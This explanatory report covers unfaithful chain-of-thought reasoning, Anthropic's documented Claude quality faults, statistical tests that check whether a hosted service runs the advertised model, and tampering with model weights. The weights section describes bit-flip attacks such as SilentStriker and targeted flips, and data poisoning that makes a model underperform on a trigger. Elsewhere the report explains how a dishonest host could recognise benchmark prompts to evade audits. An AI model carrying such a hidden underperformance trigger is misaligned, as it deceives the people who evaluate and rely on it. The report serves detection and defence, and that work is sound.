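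Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much each step affects the answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the two effects:

TTS = ½ × ( |change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered| )

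TTS stands for True-Thinking Score. Suppose changing a step lowers the answer's probability from 0.900 to 0.896 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.300 to 0.296 when they are altered. Both drops are 0.004, so the step's score is 0.004. The researchers treated steps that scored 0.005 or less as having minimal effect.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B fell below this threshold, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Even passages where a model seemed to check its own work sometimes had almost no effect. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place, and the model gave a wrong answer despite the check.

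A low score doesn't prove that a step is fake. If a model has already worked out the same result twice, changing a third copy may make no difference. The high-scoring steps did matter. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but quickly lost accuracy when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. A reader can't easily tell the two kinds apart because they are mixed throughout the text.

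The study first appeared in October 2025, and its current version includes models from 2026, so the finding isn't limited to obsolete systems. But all the models it tested are open. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't easily repeat the test on those models, and anyone who judges the models by their reasoning may be reading only a summary.

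Quanta Magazine also describes experiments in which the content of a model's reasoning steps hardly mattered. In one, researchers replaced correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task didn't suffer. In another, rows of meaningless dots worked in place of readable steps.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that some well-known criticisms of AI reasoning came from a training quirk in older models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. He was answering a study by Apple researchers in which models' accuracy collapsed on certain tasks. His reply doesn't address whether the written steps cause the answer.

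### Explaining a method without carrying it out

A model can also describe the right procedure but fail to follow it. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, calls this "computational split-brain syndrome". Asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 was larger. Asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly and worked through the same pair correctly as an example. GPT-4o also got the comparison wrong but explained the method correctly.

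Zhang argues that this weakness comes from the design of language models. In Zhang's account, models learn to explain a method and to carry it out from different patterns in their training text, and nothing in training makes the explanation guide the execution. Zhang predicts that the problem will persist in larger models unless their architecture changes.

The evidence for such a broad claim is thin. It comes mainly from older models such as Llama 2, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the analysis leaves out models that use tools or explicit reasoning steps. Zhang also cites a proof that writing intermediate steps expands the range of problems a model can solve. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. A model probably couldn't do that without being able to carry out long arguments reliably.

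Nobody seems to have published a retest of the decimal example on models from late 2026, so it is unclear whether any still make this mistake. But damage can create the same gap between explaining a method and applying it in a model that didn't have it before. The pruned model that worked on the egg problem, for instance, set out the right steps and then multiplied 32 by 6 incorrectly. An evaluator who only asked it to explain how to solve such problems might have found nothing wrong.

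### Checking the steps instead of reading them

Written reasoning is still useful if someone checks every step. A false statement in a solution is a mistake, whatever happened inside the model. In Charisma's case, the damaged model multiplied 480 minutes of work by "5 minutes per hour". Checking the units exposes the error, because a rate per hour has to be multiplied by hours.

Ma and colleagues found that a detailed list of things to check can help a model grade proofs. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3's grades were within one point of the experts' for about 50% of proofs. With both, the figure rose to 77%. Experts grading the same proof agreed that closely 88% of the time.

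This method requires someone to write a reference solution and marking scheme, which is difficult for new problems. Intact models make mistakes too, so one false step doesn't show that a model is damaged. An evaluator would need to find that a suspect copy makes more errors than the reference model on the same problems. A flawless solution is also weak evidence that a model is intact if the model could have memorized it.

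When a problem has a single correct answer, checking the answer first is simpler. A program that compared 12,000 with 200 would mark Charisma's solution wrong however well it was written. Checking the steps then helps show what went wrong and can also catch a model that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

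## Could anyone tell when deployed models got worse?

Users noticed problems before the companies' own tests detected them, but they could rarely show what was wrong. Anthropic has twice traced weeks of complaints about its Claude models to faults that its evaluations had missed. Outsiders who can't inspect a service can test whether its responses look like those of the advertised model and whether it can still solve hard problems.

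### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its release. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same frozen model file (recorded in Willison, 2024). But a model's answers can change even when its file doesn't, because other software sits between the weights and the users. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in that software that made Claude worse in August and September 2025.

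The first was a routing error. From August 5, it sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people were affected repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon Bedrock, which also sells access to Claude, the error never affected more than 0.18% of requests, so an evaluator testing Claude there would almost certainly have missed it.

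The second fault, which began on August 25, produced the most visible errors in the text of the three. Misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in some English answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was in the step that picks the next token. The software picks from only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. To find them quickly, it used an approximate search that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. For some combinations of settings, a compiler bug made the search drop the most likely token. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden this bug since December 2024 with a workaround for a different problem, and exposed it by removing the workaround in late August.

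Suppose Claude is solving the pencil problem and gives "13" a probability of 0.97 and "12" a probability of 0.02. If the software drops "13", Claude will probably write "12" and continue in fluent English. Dropping a token can also garble the text, for example when only one token would complete a half-written word. Anthropic didn't report how often dropped tokens led to each result, or how misrouted answers read. Dropped tokens and misrouting could both plausibly have left most of the prose intact.

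### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed them

Anthropic gave several reasons for the delay:

- Its benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers.
- The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the reports seem contradictory.
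- It had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems. When negative reports jumped on August 29, nobody immediately linked them to the traffic change made that day.

The token-picking fault was especially hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

By late August, developers were widely sharing examples of bad answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic said in its status updates, *Model output quality* (2025), that detailed user reports helped it find the bugs. The company developed more sensitive evaluations and began running them continuously on the servers that handle real requests. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which would catch a repeat of the second fault but not necessarily the other two.

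Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought Anthropic relied too much on evaluations and too little on unit tests, which check one piece of software at a time. His criticism fits the token-picking fault, because a program can check directly whether the most probable token is still among the candidates, without asking Claude any questions. But this bug came and went depending on what ran before and after the token-picking step, so a test of that step alone might have passed.

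### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next problems were in Claude Code, a product built on Claude. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes, none of which altered a model's weights.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, but users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, and the company restored high effort on April 7.

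On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code that deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each change to a program remain available to the model. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, to make idle sessions faster and cheaper for users to resume. Instead, the software kept deleting it on every turn after that, sometimes in the middle of a task. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

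On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing text the model reads before a user's message. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. This hurt the quality of the model's code, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

All three changes left the model able to write fluent text. The lost reasoning was the easiest to spot, but a user would have had to follow a session for several turns to notice it, because each message could look sensible by itself. The word limits made answers shorter, as intended.

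Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' everyday use of Claude Code reproduced the problems at first. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests and tests of the whole program. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most terminal sessions. Many employees were also using a different version from the public one. After engineers began investigating, they needed more than a week to find the cause.

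The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Looking at each score separately before the release wouldn't have helped, because the smaller set of evaluations run then had shown no drop.

Complaints alone don't prove that a model has become worse. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. Users can also be wrong about the cause. In 2025 some suspected Anthropic of deliberately weakening its models to save money. The company denied this both times, and the faults it described are enough to explain the complaints.

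### One model, many hosts

Anyone may host an open-weight model, so outsiders can compare copies that should be identical. In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at various hosts by running that year's 30 AIME problems 32 times at each host, with reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the median scores in mid-August and again on August 20.

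| Host | First results | August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

The hosts all advertised the same model, but a typical run solved 28 of the 30 problems at the best hosts, 24 at Azure and 11 at CompactifAI.

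Lucas Pickup of Microsoft explained that Azure scored lower because an older version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, had ignored the effort setting and run every request at medium. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure's score matched the best. Anthropic deliberately made the same kind of change to Claude Code the following March and considered the loss in performance slight. The two models may respond differently to the setting, but Azure's 13-point drop shows how much a lower effort setting can reduce scores on problems that need long solutions.

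CompactifAI's low score probably came from compression. The company sells heavily compressed models and had advertised that they "retain original accuracy". Willison found no explanation for Amazon's score. In *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, ndurner describes a later comparison that still put Amazon about 10 points behind the leaders on AIME and 6.3 behind on GPQA Diamond, though its scores later improved. ndurner also ran the smaller gpt-oss-20b on two combinations of hardware and software, and the results on security tests sometimes differed by 10 points or more. A customer who saw only one score would have had trouble telling a faulty host from a weak model.

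### Does a service match the model it advertises?

Statisticians can look for a change without grading answers. They collect responses from a service and from a reference model, then test whether both sets could have come from the same source. A test's *power* is the chance that it flags a service that differs from the reference model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced an influential version. For any two responses to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. If a service runs the reference model, its responses should match the reference's about as often as each source's responses match one another. The test measures the difference:

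D = (average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the service) − 2 × (average matches between them)

If responses match at an average of 12 positions within each source but only 9 between the two, D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. The researchers then estimated how large D would get by chance if both sources were the same.

With 10 responses to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models. One company's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5-Turbo did.

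However, a service that differs isn't necessarily worse. On a programming test, D explained only 39% of the variation in the difference in accuracy between two services. Some pairs gave very different answers but scored almost the same, often because both failed in different ways.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, asked the service for only one response to each prompt and the reference model for 100. They scored each response by how unexpected its tokens were to the reference model, then calculated the response's rank:

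r = (reference responses with a lower score + U × reference responses with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 83 reference responses have lower scores and none tie, r is 0.83. For a genuine copy, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so over many prompts the ranks should be evenly spread. The researchers measured any unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

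ω² = 1/(12n) + sum over i of ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. With four prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are close to these and give an ω² of 0.02. Ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38, because all four responses were more unexpected than most of the reference's. With only four prompts, even a value of 0.38 could be chance, so the researchers used 100 prompts.

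The experiment tested services that answered some requests with a quantized copy of the model and the rest with the original. The table gives the test's power, averaged over all shares of quantized responses from 0% to 100%.

| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.642 | 0.132 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.586 | 0.049 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.392 | 0.049 |

The researchers had set the test to flag a genuine service 5% of the time, so 0.049 means it couldn't detect the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma at all. Gao and colleagues' method did little better on the same 8-bit copies, with 0.158 for Llama, 0.090 for Mistral and 0.043 for Gemma.

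Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also had trouble detecting 8-bit copies. They trained text classifiers to tell the output of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. They also tried Gao and colleagues' test. For smaller models, its power was below 0.2 even when every response came from the 8-bit copy. For larger models, it was no better than chance when 20% of the responses came from the copy. Gao and colleagues had found the test strong against 8-bit copies. Differences in prompts and settings may explain part of the conflict between their results and those of Zhu and colleagues, but Cai and colleagues used a setup very similar to Gao and colleagues'.

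Failing to detect an 8-bit copy matters more to a customer who paid for full precision than to someone worried about reasoning, because rounding to 8 bits usually causes no measurable loss. A more serious weakness is that these tests cover only the start of a response. Zhu and colleagues stopped at 30 tokens, and Gao and colleagues stopped at 50 in most experiments and 250 in the rest. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and much of the damage from quantization builds up as it writes.

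### Honest services differ too

Two honest companies can run the same model with different settings, and a test that compares responses may flag both. One service in Zhu and colleagues' study left out the space at the start of each response. Gao and colleagues' method flagged the service every time when the space was missing, but only 21% of the time after the researchers put it back.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for such differences. They generated responses from the genuine model under 16 to 19 configurations that an honest host might use, and set each test's threshold high enough to tolerate all of them. They then simulated a dishonest host that answered 10% of requests with a similar but cheaper model. With 200 requests, their adapted versions of the two older tests had zero power to detect the substitution.

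Their own test first finds the temperature (a setting for how random a model's choices are) that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the responses that still look very unlikely to have come from the advertised model. A change of settings tends to shift the whole batch, whereas occasionally substituting another model leaves a few odd responses. With the same 200 requests, the test caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It wrongly flagged each of the 26 ordinary honest services at most 6.9% of the time. The requests for one audit cost at most 16 cents.

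This test is a poor way to look for damage from quantization, though. The configurations it tolerated included 4-bit weights, and services that ran models at 4 bits almost always passed when responses were short. With longer responses, the test flagged some 4-bit copies of Gemma in up to about half of audits, but several of the services running those copies also ignored the temperature setting, which might explain the result.

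The choice of prompt can make quantization easier to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit copies of a very small Qwen model. It reports detecting the 4-bit copy in 42% of queries when the prompt allowed many different answers, but in only 6% when the answers were more predictable. The false-alarm rate was about 5%. *KBF* (2026) describes a test built from questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine services. It needs only the developer's official service for comparison, so it also works for models whose weights are secret, but it would not help if the official service itself had become worse.

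### Testing ability with long solutions

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, compares hosts by what their copies of the models can do. It first tested tool calls, the structured requests a model writes to run a search or another program. For its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, it sent each host 4,000 requests and checked whether the copy called a tool in the same cases as the official service and whether its calls had the required format.

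Because models choose tokens partly at random, even repeated runs of the official K2 Thinking service scored only about 76% for agreement with one another. Moonshot therefore accepted any host that scored above 73%. In November 2025, two hosts scored below that, and the share of correctly formatted calls ranged from 83% to 100%. A host can pass one check and fail the other. Groq's copy of an earlier K2 model formatted every call correctly but often made calls at the wrong times, so it scored only 69.5% for agreement, below that model's pass mark of 80%.

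These failures can occur with undamaged weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran Moonshot's published weights on vLLM and found that tool calling was badly broken. The official service had made more than 1,200 calls in the same test without a formatting error.

In 2026, Moonshot released a broader set of tests, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many odd benchmark scores had come from hosts using the wrong settings, but that outside hosts also differed from the official service in other ways. The verifier first checks that a host enforces the right settings, then tests image reading, tool calls, programming and AIME problems.

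The AIME test covers long reasoning. The model attempts the problems 32 times and can write up to 98,304 tokens per solution. Moonshot included the test to catch quantization damage and KV cache faults that short benchmarks miss, since short answers make little use of the cache. The official service averaged 98.4%, which gives hosts a score to match.

Moonshot's announcement doesn't include an example of a host that passed the short tests and failed this one, though other results make such a case plausible. A 3-bit copy of Qwen3-4B lost 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 57 on AIME, and Azure's settings fault was obvious on AIME. But a score of 98.4% means these problems have become easy for K2.6, so a damaged copy might still solve nearly all of them, as the 3-bit QwQ-32B did on GSM8K.

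Running all the tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. That is reasonable for a company checking its hosts before a release, but expensive for a customer who wants to check every day.

### Faults that either kind of test would miss

A fault that affects few requests barely changes an average score. For example, attempting 30 AIME problems 32 times each produces 960 solutions. If a routing error ruined 0.8% of them, as Anthropic's might have in early August 2025, about eight would fail and the score would fall by less than a point. At the error's peak of 16%, about 154 could fail, which would be easy to notice. But the peak lasted only hours, so an evaluator would have needed to test during that time.

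Tests can also miss a fault by checking the wrong part of a service. The 2026 faults affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, which programs use to send requests directly to Claude. An outsider who ran AIME through the API that April would have found nothing wrong. Even inside Claude Code, a set of separate math problems wouldn't have triggered the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, because that bug occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour.

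Comparing responses might have caught the word limits. When a host added its own system prompt, Mei and colleagues' test flagged it in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones. But nobody outside Anthropic has a trusted copy of Claude to compare with, so outsiders would have needed to save responses from before the change. Even then, the test would have shown only that something was different, not that the code had become worse.

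A dishonest host could pass either kind of test by recognizing it. Cai and colleagues say a host could compare each incoming prompt with a list of known benchmark questions, send any match to the genuine model and answer the rest with a cheaper one. The AIME problems are public, and sending each one 32 times makes them even easier to spot. Gao and colleagues' test also repeats its prompts. Zhu and colleagues designed theirs to be less conspicuous, using prompts from real conversations and sending each only once. They hadn't tried it against a host that knew how it worked, and such a host could use the genuine model for prompts likely to reveal the substitution.

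Gao and colleagues' test examines only the responses it receives, so a reseller could pass it and still use another model for everyone except the tester. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of well-known models, therefore cautions against treating a pass as proof of honest service.

Hosts could instead prove what they are running. Cai and colleagues favor trusted hardware, which isolates a computation and lets a customer verify which software and weights it used. On a busy server, this reduced throughput by less than 3%. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptographic checks on a small, selected share of requests, which reduces throughput by less than 1% and requires no special hardware. Either method could expose a host that secretly swapped or quantized a model, but not a fault in a program that the host runs faithfully, because the proof would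 confirm only that the computation ran as specified.

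## Can tampering break reasoning and leave the text natural?

Tampering can, to a large extent, break a model's reasoning and leave its text natural. Researchers have changed a few dozen bits in a language model so that it failed nearly all the math problems it used to solve but still wrote readable English. The same changes erased much of its factual knowledge, and some of its answers were too odd to fool a careful reader. An operator's best defense is to check whether the model's weights have changed, rather than judge the model by its writing.

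### Where someone can alter a model

In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif points out that tampering can happen at every stage from training to serving. Four places matter most:

- **Training data:** Someone adds harmful examples, so the finished model is faulty from the start. It might, for instance, learn to underperform whenever a certain trigger appears.
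- **The stored file:** Someone changes or replaces the weights on a disk or a download site.
- **Conversion:** Someone who quantizes the model releases an altered copy. Quantization changes the file anyway, so a difference from the original proves nothing.
- **Memory:** Someone changes the weights after the software has loaded them, while the file on disk stays intact.

*Position*, a paper on the machine-learning supply chain, reports that attackers have already exploited some weaknesses in how people share open models. Its example of a malicious replacement is malware, which is much cruder than a model that reasons badly. The best measurements of fluent but wrong models come from *bit-flip attacks*, which change a model's weights in memory by switching stored 0s to 1s or 1s to 0s.

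### Fifty changed bits

In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) changed 50 bits in an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than one in a billion of its bits. The model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 65.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4o rated how natural the answers sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average rating fell only from 66.0 to 61.1 according to the paper's introduction, or to 63.0 according to its detailed results. An earlier method, GenBFA, cut accuracy to zero but produced gibberish with a naturalness rating of 0.

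The table shows the detailed results for all five models at 8 bits, before and after the attack.

| Model | GSM8K | Naturalness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.3% → 12.3% | 78.1 → 60.5 | 24.7 → 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% → 7.6% | 66.0 → 63.0 | 19.5 → 60.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% → 8.7% | 83.4 → 66.8 | 23.9 → 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.2% → 0.0% | 91.2 → 60.8 | 28.1 → 114.2 |
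| QwQ-32B | 94.7% → 9.1% | 83.8 → 61.2 | 11.0 → 65.7 |

Naturalness held up best in Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 17 to 30 points in the other four models. Xu and colleagues also told GPT-4o, which rated the answers, to be tolerant and to ignore facts and logic. An answer could score 60 to 80 even if it was awkward or meaningless, as long as GPT-4o could understand some of it. All five damaged models scored in that range, and so did the intact Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the ratings don't separate good prose from poor prose very well.

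The sample answers are just as mixed. Only the one about the world's tallest mountain would get past most readers. The damaged Llama-3.1-8B named Mauna Kea in a fluent sentence, and that answer is defensible if one measures from the sea floor. When asked for the boiling point of water in Celsius, the model wrote that it was hoping for something like 0.7 or 1.2, and when asked about relativity, it rambled about some paragraphs being complicated.

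The attack left the same model's text readable but damaged more than its reasoning. Its score fell from 74.8% to 12.6% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and from 49.3% to 5.1% on DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic.

Perplexity at least doubled in every model, so an operator who had saved the intact model's score on the same text could also have caught the tampering easily. Someone who only read the answers would not have had this warning.

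Xu and colleagues tested models with 3 to 32 billion weights, quantized to 8 or 4 bits. They assumed that the attacker knew every weight, could precisely change chosen bits, and was targeting a small device without error-correcting memory. They didn't test mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and are common in large deployments. Attackers may not need to know the weights for long, since *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes a later attack that doesn't require the victim's weights.

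### Altering only a few answers

An attacker can also leave most of a model's abilities intact. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) changed four bits in an 8-bit copy of Qwen3-8B so that it gave false answers to two chosen questions, about the first US president and the highest mountain. The altered model still scored 81% on GSM8K.

A spot check will miss such a change unless it includes an affected question. If the tampering affects one question in 10,000, an evaluator who asks 1,000 random questions has about a 10% chance of hitting one. The side effects may be easier to find. The altered Qwen3-8B scored 48% on TriviaQA, while Xu and colleagues measured 71% for an intact 8-bit copy. The two studies may have run the test differently, however. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends this kind of attack to agents, which carry out tasks in several stages.

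### Why accidents rarely look like this

Random memory errors usually do little damage, and severe damage tends to be obvious. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave every bit in the main weights of a small 8-bit model, OPT-125M, a 3-in-10,000 chance of flipping. Perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials, reaching 6,442 in the worst, and stayed close to normal in most of the others. Some of the models with near-normal perplexity may still have lost reasoning ability, but the attack on Llama needed a far smaller share of the bits to ruin nearly everything.

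The position of a flipped bit matters more than the number of bits flipped. In *GPUHammer* (2025), researchers tested four single-bit flips on image-recognition models. Two of them could cut accuracy from as much as 80% to below 0.5%, and the other two made almost no difference.

An attacker can search for the rare changes that break reasoning but leave the text readable. When Xu and colleagues repeated their attack without trying to keep the text natural, GSM8K accuracy fell to zero, but naturalness also fell to 8.5 and perplexity rose to about 22,000. A stray memory error isn't selected to keep the text readable, so it would take luck for one to break reasoning and leave the text natural.

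Accidental damage from compression often causes different failures than tampering does. The 3-bit copy of QwQ-32B still solved 96% of GSM8K problems, while the tampered copy solved 9%. Mild quantization alone is therefore unlikely to explain why a model writes readable answers but fails easy problems. Heavy layer pruning can also produce this pattern, so it is a reason to check the weights but doesn't prove that anyone attacked them.

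### Hashes and signed files

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common type, always produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half of the hash's bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. An operator who compares a model file's hash with the original's will therefore detect a 50-bit change as reliably as a complete replacement, without running the model.

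The operator has to know the correct hash, though, and an intruder who can replace a file on a website may be able to replace the hash published beside it. Digital signatures address this. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard way to do this for models. The publisher lists the hash of every file and puts one signature on the whole list, which can include configuration files and the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) as well as the weights. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains how to check such a signature:

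1. Confirm that the signature is valid and comes from a publisher the organization trusts.
2. Read the expected hashes from the signed list.
3. Compute the hashes again from the files on disk.
4. Reject the model if any of them differ.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025.

A valid signature shows who vouched for the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model works well. If someone poisoned the training data, the publisher will sign the faulty model and every signature check will pass. An insider could also alter the weights between the end of training and the signing. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. If the weights' hashes differ between the two signatures, the weights changed in between.

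Quantized copies need their own signatures because their hashes don't match the original's. The new signature identifies who made the copy but can't prove that they converted it honestly. If the conversion always gives the same output, someone else can repeat it from the signed original and compare the hashes. Otherwise, an evaluator has to test whether the copy still has the original's abilities. Publishers can help by also signing the model's test scores, so that evaluators have reference scores nobody can change without being detected.

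Signatures also don't detect changes to the weights once the model is running. The coalition advises checking them just before loading the weights into memory, but if the copy in memory changes after that, the file on disk will still pass.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits beside the data so that the hardware can detect and correct errors. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on workstation graphics processors (GPUs) whose memory appears to protect data in blocks of 16 bytes, enough for 16 weights of an 8-bit model. The memory can correct any single flipped bit in a block and detect any two. If three or more bits flip, it may change the block to the wrong values without raising an alarm.

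This protection is enough for most accidental bit flips, and it would also have stopped the attack in *GPUHammer*. *GPUHammer* found that it slows machine-learning programs by 3–10% and uses about 6.5% of the memory. It is often off by default on systems with these GPUs.

Lin and colleagues caused far more flips. With error correction off, they found 387 cases of two flips in one block and two cases of three flips, across four GPU models. With error correction on, about once an hour one GPU had an error that it could detect but not correct, and each time it was unusable until someone reset it. They found 94 such errors and only one that went undetected. An attacker trying to make dozens of precise, undetected changes this way would probably crash the GPU long before finishing.

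However, Lin and colleagues also used these errors to take control of the host computer. Someone with that control could write new weights into memory, and the hardware would treat them as valid data. Error correction also doesn't protect against a model that someone altered before loading it.

In August, OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, summarized NVIDIA's updated advice. NVIDIA recommends that operators turn on error correction without treating it as a complete defense, limit the GPU's access to the host's memory, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. The attack didn't work on the GPUs with high-bandwidth memory that Lin and colleagues tested. Data centers commonly use such GPUs, so the known danger is greater for workstations.

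### Checking the weights in memory

An operator can also hash the weights in memory at regular intervals. This catches any lasting change to them, even one made by an intruder with full control of the computer, unless the intruder has also tampered with the check. It misses changes reversed before the next check and processor errors that don't alter the weights.

Xu and colleagues consider scanning billions of weights too demanding for small devices. That objection is weaker for a server that checks every ten minutes, because an ordinary model already reads nearly all of its weights to produce each token.

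Liu and Chen tried to make flips less harmful instead of detecting them. They rearranged each model's calculations so that no single weight could have an outsized effect. This made reading a prompt take 5–14% longer and writing each token take 0.5–10% longer. None of their protected models failed in 1,000 trials with random flips, but they counted a model as failed only when its perplexity passed 100. The attack that ruined Llama-3.1-8B raised that model's perplexity only to 60, so the trials don't show whether the method would stop an attack designed to keep the text natural.

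### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test gives a running model a fixed input and compares the result with one the operator saved when the model was healthy. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that compares the exact numbers from the last layer, so it can detect damage that wouldn't change the model's answer.

The experiment flipped one random bit at a time, 500,000 times per model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a longer test text caught more of the flips but took more time. The last column shows the extra time when the test runs after every prompt.

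| Length of test text | Flips detected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 tokens | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 100 tokens | 89.6% | 2.2% |
| 200 tokens | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 98.1% | 17.0% |

With 200 tokens, the test detected 91% to nearly 100% of flips across ten models. The flips it missed were mostly in the least significant digits of a weight and had no meaningful effect on perplexity. When there were several flips at once, it detected close to 100%. It also caught every example of two published attacks that used 5 to 25 flips to remove a model's safety training. Tahmasivand and colleagues didn't try the test on Xu and colleagues' attack, but 50 flips that ruin a model's answers would almost certainly change the numbers in its last layer.

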